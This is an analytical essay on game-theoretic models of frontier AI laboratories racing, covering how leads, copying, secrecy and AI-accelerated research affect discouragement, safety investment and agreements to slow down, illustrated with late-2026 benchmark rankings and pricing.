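*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms, one of which can be ahead. Each can race, pace itself by advancing only as fast as safety research does, or pause, and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than AI can when a firm races. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of the safety research.

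Suppose a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits by 20 percent a year, its rival's progress lowers them by 10 percent, and safety advances at half of full speed. Each firm's profits then grow by 10 percent a year if both race and by 5 percent if both keep pace with safety. Suppose also that the risk of disaster is the same however far ahead of safety the leading firm gets. When that risk is below 5 percent a year, racing is better even for the two firms together, and they can't sustain pacing.

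If a firm's rival will race anyway, the rival's progress lowers the firm's profits whatever the firm does, and the firm gains a full 10 points of growth by racing instead of pacing. Both racing and pacing are therefore equilibria when the risk is between 5 and 10 percent, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Above 10 percent, pacing is still an equilibrium but constant racing is not.

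A firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader may pause to let the follower catch up, but only if it expects the follower to pace afterwards. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader facing a rival that would never slow down earns 1.5 percent less by waiting for the rival than by racing immediately. If the leader is already far ahead of safety, it races forever, because safety would take too long to catch up.

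The follower in this model never gives up because the model assumes that development costs nothing and that only the leader's technology is dangerous, so a follower's progress adds no risk. The result is therefore weak evidence against discouragement. In the patent races and raffles, a follower gave up to save money that it would probably have wasted. Real laboratories also have to pay for chips and staff, even when they are far behind.

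A leader can also hide its progress by keeping a new model inside the company. In an extension, firms see each other's technology, and earn money from their own, only after a fixed delay. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds. With the growth rates above, a discount rate of 15 percent and a disaster risk of 6 percent a year, firms can sustain pacing with a delay of up to about two years. At a risk of 5.5 percent, the limit is about one year. When the risk is above 10 percent, they can sustain pacing with any delay, because avoiding the risk is in each firm's interest. In the 2016 model, by contrast, the race was safer when teams knew less about each other. Teams in that model chose only once, so they couldn't punish a rival for speeding up.

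Gan's model treats all laboratories as equal, but its payoffs can give a rough idea of how an early lead would change their incentives. The contest part of a laboratory's hurdle depends on how much another month would improve its chance of winning, compared with what it would lose in a catastrophe. The table shows the hurdles for three laboratories when one starts ahead of two tied followers, before any of them changes speed.

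| Lead | Leader's hurdle | Each follower's hurdle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 1 year | 7.0% | 7.8% |
| 2 years | 4.6% | 6.1% |

Every laboratory has less reason to race when one is ahead, and a two-year lead discourages the followers considerably. But the leader's hurdle falls most, because it has the most to lose. *Racing to the Precipice* similarly finds that a leader with a comfortable lead can take more safety precautions. Experiments give some reason to doubt that leaders would behave this way. The favourites in Munich and the leaders in Abu Dhabi kept bidding when, in theory, they should have eased off, though their bids couldn't cause a catastrophe.

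Laggards may also respond by taking more risk rather than making less effort. In the two-team example above, the follower could have overtaken the leader only by accepting less than half the leader's level of safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tests this choice with pairs of people who race each other. Each player chooses between safe development and unsafe development, which is faster but may end badly. Falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development. Weightlifters just behind the leaders similarly attempted heavier weights, but they risked only their own medals.

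## What the findings imply for four to six frontier AI laboratories

A laboratory that could be in front within weeks has little reason to give up. In late 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in that position. Meta was some way behind them. With xAI (the part of SpaceX that makes the Grok models) and the strongest Chinese laboratory, the field numbers about six.

### How large the lead is and how long it lasts

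The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index from March 2023 to February 2024. The lead then changed hands 17 times by June 2026, and the median model held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

The count of 17 makes the companies look more evenly matched than they were, because these changes are between models and a company's new model can overtake its own earlier one. OpenAI's o1 led for longer than any other model since GPT-4, at a little over three months by Epoch AI's estimate. But o1 had replaced another OpenAI model, o1-mini, on Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, so the company led for about six and a half months before Google passed it in March 2025.

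The lead kept changing in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166 points, two more than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). By 23 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had drawn level with Astra, and Google was closer to the top than at any time since February (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Within four weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic had released newer flagships, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. These two then topped the index (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

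A lead in points converts only roughly into months. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a two-point lead is worth a little under two months. Epoch AI also finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points, or four months. That implies a rate of 24 points a year, at which a two-point lead is worth one month.

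Artificial Analysis, which has its own index, has ranked the models differently but also found small gaps at the top. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) gives Google 59 points, Anthropic 58, OpenAI 57 and Meta 50. Meta still scored a point higher than Claude Fable 5.1, which had tied with Google's newest model on Epoch AI's index in October. Meta was therefore probably only months behind.

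Fable 5.2 then took the lead with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. GPT-6.2 Astra was three points behind. But the blogger Zvi points out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 leads only at its maximum setting. One setting lower, it ties with its rivals at 62.

### Would a lead settle the contest?

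A short lead can still discourage rivals if the contest is decisive enough. Nobody has measured how decisive this one is, but recent prices suggest that being slightly ahead doesn't win the market. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic charged 8 dollars per million input tokens (pieces of words) for Fable 5.2, down from 10 for the previous version. Eight days later, OpenAI cut its flagship's price by 20 percent, to the same 8 dollars, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A company that could win customers simply by being first would have less need to cut prices, although falling costs could also explain the cuts.

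Customers don't choose models by ranking alone. GPT-6.2 Astra tied for first on Epoch AI's index, yet Zvi found that user feedback on it was mostly negative, and he kept using the older Opus 5.5 for most of his work.

There also seem to be several prizes. When GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's general index, it set a record of 170 points in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. Tom's Hardware reports that Gemini 4 Carbon led overall but did worse on knowledge work than models from Meta and xAI and one from China. Meta also sells a cheap model for repetitive tasks, for 10 cents per million input tokens. Like the golfers competing for second place behind Woods, these companies have something to gain without beating the leader. Their shares of revenue would be better evidence than test results, because a company can win a test that few customers care about.

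AI laboratories can see their rivals' released models but not their internal ones. OpenAI reduced this secrecy in late 2026 by publishing its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* describes a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to the next internal model. Any laboratory's real lead may therefore be longer than public rankings suggest, and rivals can't be discouraged by a lead they don't know about.

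Followers also catch up quickly, whether by copying or through their own work. Besides the four-month lag of open-weight models, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The open-weight lag is longer in some areas, such as cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model scores about the same as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. The four-month figure may also be too low, because developers of open-weight models seem to tune them more aggressively to the tests.

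Being able to copy gives followers more reason to stay in the race, but they may also wait for others to do the expensive work, as some drug companies seem to have done. Copying also gives the leader less to gain from speed. In Gan's ideal case, every laboratory publishes its findings immediately. Because none can then get ahead, and each one's research adds to a danger they all bear, they slow to the pace that a common rule would set. In practice, copying takes months, so the leader keeps a temporary advantage.

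### Five laboratories, one of them three months ahead

Suppose five laboratories compete for one prize and one of them is three months ahead, almost as long as o1 stayed at the top. As in Gan's model, each month of lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against any rival by *e* to the power κ.

At κ = 0.075, Gan's value, a three-month lead multiplies the leader's odds against each follower by 1.25. With four followers, the leader's chance is 1.25/(1.25 + 4), or 24 percent, and each follower's is 19 percent. At κ = 0.5, the same lead multiplies the odds by 4.5, which gives the leader a 53 percent chance and each follower 12 percent. The last column of the table shows how many percentage points a follower adds to its chance by arriving a month earlier if the others' dates don't change.

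| κ | Lead | Leader's chance | Each follower's chance | Gain from a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | None | 20% | 20% | 1.2 |
| 0.075 | 3 months | 24% | 19% | 1.2 |
| 0.075 | 12 months | 38% | 15% | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | None | 20% | 20% | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 3 months | 53% | 12% | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 99% | 0.2% | 0.2 |

A three-month lead reduces a follower's reward for speed by only about 4 percent at κ = 0.075, too little to notice, but by about a third at κ = 0.5. The number of laboratories matters less. At κ = 0.5, going from four laboratories to six lowers the leader's chance of winning from 60 to 47 percent and each follower's from 13 to 11 percent.

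But a follower three months behind gains over five times as much from a month of progress at κ = 0.5 as at κ = 0.075. If the prize is worth 300 billion dollars, that month is worth about 19 billion instead of 3.5 billion. A more decisive contest would therefore make followers try less than they would in an equally decisive race between equals, but probably more than they do now. The follower's reward at κ = 0.5 falls below its level at κ = 0.075 only when the lead reaches about eight months. As a race becomes more decisive, all the labs might therefore speed up at first, with some giving up only later.

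### When AI speeds up AI research

The most likely cause of such a change is AI that does AI research. Suppose a laboratory's odds depend on how much more capable its model is than its rivals'. If research becomes twice as fast everywhere, a three-month lead becomes twice as large a gap in capability. Each month of lead then counts twice as much, so κ rises from 0.075 to 0.15 and the leader's chance rises from 24 to 28 percent. For κ to reach 0.5, research would have to become almost seven times as fast.

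The lead also grows if only the leader has the AI that speeds up research. A laboratory that starts three months ahead and works at double speed for six months does a year's work while its rivals do half a year's, so its lead grows to nine months at their pace. At κ = 0.5, it then has a 96 percent chance of winning, and each follower has about a 1 percent chance.

There are signs that research is already speeding up. On 5 November 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published an assessment of the acceleration of AI research at Anthropic (linked in Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models*, 2026). Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, writes that evaluators found the company's pace had doubled. Zvi's *AI #194* reports that some people responded by expecting an explosive acceleration sooner, including the forecaster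 Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects it in 2027. Zvi thinks that many people changed their forecasts too much.

A doubling at one laboratory needn't produce a lasting lead. Its rivals may be getting similar help from their own models, and Anthropic began selling access to a better model four days after METR's assessment. A laboratory that kept its best research model to itself would be more likely to gain a lasting lead, but it would give up the revenue from selling access, which it might need to pay for computing power.

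Other changes could make the contest more decisive. Customers might find it harder to switch providers once one laboratory's AI runs much of their business, or the leader might get first claim on scarce chips. In Gan's scenario with three equal laboratories, doubling κ raises capability research from 50 percent of computing power to its ceiling of 95 percent, while halving κ reduces it to 8 percent.

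### Companies that stopped

Several companies have given up training frontier models. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, which had been training its own large models. That June, Amazon hired the chief executive and other staff of Adept. In August, the founders of Character.AI returned to Google, and Character.AI decided to rely more on other developers' models.

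Inflection's staff left a month after GPT-4 lost the longest lead on record, so the timing fits discouragement. Adept and Character.AI gave other reasons. Adept said it would otherwise have had to spend a great deal of attention on raising money for its models. This resembles the entry price in the engineering contest, which can drive out a follower even when the leader isn't overwhelming. Character.AI said that many more models had become available, so it no longer needed to train its own from scratch. But neither company had much to gain by admitting that it couldn't win, so their explanations don't rule out discouragement.

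A long gap between releases is even harder to interpret. Google released models irregularly for much of 2026, then took the lead on Artificial Analysis's index and released three models in nine days that November. Before then, an observer could easily have concluded that it was falling out of the race.

The remaining trailing companies don't seem to be holding back on spending. Meta set up a new laboratory after its Llama 4 models disappointed in 2025, and has since returned to within months of the leaders. Zvi suggests in *AI #196* that SpaceX should probably give up and supply computing power instead, but that isn't the company's plan. Spending is an imperfect measure of effort, because the same data centre can train a model, serve customers or be rented to a rival.

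### What discouragement would do to safety

Gan's model suggests that a follower would have to be very discouraged before it slowed down and gave everyone more time to learn about the dangers. With five evenly matched laboratories and a prize worth three times one laboratory's business, the racing hurdle (how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a laboratory accepts the delay) is 76 percent at κ = 0.5. For a follower three months behind, it is 59 percent. Four evenly matched laboratories already race as fast as they can at a hurdle of 10.6 percent, so this follower would too. It would have to be more than eight months behind before it slowed at all.

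Real laboratories would probably slow sooner than those in Gan's model. The model's laboratories lose no revenue when they take computing power from customers, whereas a real company would lose money it could spend elsewhere.

If the follower quits altogether, other companies can take on its staff and chips. Microsoft hired researchers from Inflection, and Amazon hired researchers from Adept. A company that followed Zvi's advice to SpaceX would let others use its computing power, possibly including the leader. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, when the same total resources are divided among fewer laboratories, each spends a larger share on safety, but having more resources each also brings AGI sooner.

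A follower might instead take more risk or cut safety work to gain speed. This seems most tempting when a small gain in speed could put it in front, and the top laboratories were in that position in late 2026. Evidence that followers aren't discouraged is therefore not reassuring about safety, because the close race that keeps them trying also gives them a reason to cut safety work.

A laboratory with a secure lead could be more careful, but recent leads would not give it much time. The median time a company's model stays on top is seven weeks, so a company that paused for two months would usually lose first place. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month delay by all three laboratories lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 47 percent. A leader that used a three-month lead to delay alone would lower it much less, because its rivals would go on as before.

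A leader may also prefer to extend its lead. At κ = 0.5, a laboratory that is three months ahead adds 12 percentage points to its chance of winning by gaining another month, twice as much as a follower would add. But the leader also has more to lose in a catastrophe, which weakens its incentive to race. In Gan's model these two effects nearly cancel out, and the leader's racing hurdle is 73 percent, hardly lower than in a level race.

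Secrecy also affects whether a leader slows down. A leader that underestimates its lead may race when it could safely slow down, while one that hides a large lead could slow down without anyone noticing. More openness would help a cautious leader judge how much time it has, but it would also show followers how far behind they are. In the experimental AI race, falling behind made people more likely to choose unsafe development.

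### Agreements to slow down

Laboratories talked a good deal about slowing down in late 2026. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan expects it to have no effect on the race, because each laboratory gains as much from speed as before. Within two months of signing, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models in the same ten-day period.

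Some companies also acted alone. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote a second essay on pacing the frontier, which set out five things that AI legislation should include and described steps Anthropic had already taken. OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company in some form. When OpenAI published its perplexity figures, its chief executive, Sam Altman, hoped the field could "agree" on common limits.

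A laboratory that slowed down unilaterally would be less likely to persuade its rivals to follow in a field of five than in a field of two. In Gan's model, when one laboratory slows slightly, the others follow only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times one laboratory's business, which is eight times with four laboratories, 15 with five and 24 with six. Below that value, the others speed up if they still can, because each now has a better chance of winning, and the extra reward for speed outweighs the fear of losing what they now stand to gain.

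A common limit avoids this, but the laboratories would need something to measure. Perplexity captures better methods as well as more computing power, but it covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Zvi notes that OpenAI's figures hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all the progress came from later stages. A limit on perplexity alone would not have restrained that progress. Different models also divide text into different units, which makes their scores hard to compare.

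These joint steps don't look much like an alliance against a leader, because the accord's signatories included all three leading companies. A limit that slowed everyone equally would favour whoever was ahead, because it would preserve the ranking. A laggard would do better with a rule that stopped the leader at a given level of capability and let the others catch up.

Laboratories may find a common limit easier to accept when the lead changes often. A laboratory that was first in October and third in November can't be sure whether a rule starting next spring would protect its own lead or a rival's. If AI research speeds up enough for one laboratory to pull away, that uncertainty will disappear, and the followers will have more reason to refuse a rule that keeps them behind.

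Individual companies seem to compete more by targeting the leader. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it advertised a better score than Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at about 5 percent of the estimated cost. OpenAI compared Astra below its maximum setting with Fable 5.2 at its maximum, where Fable 5.2 is most expensive.
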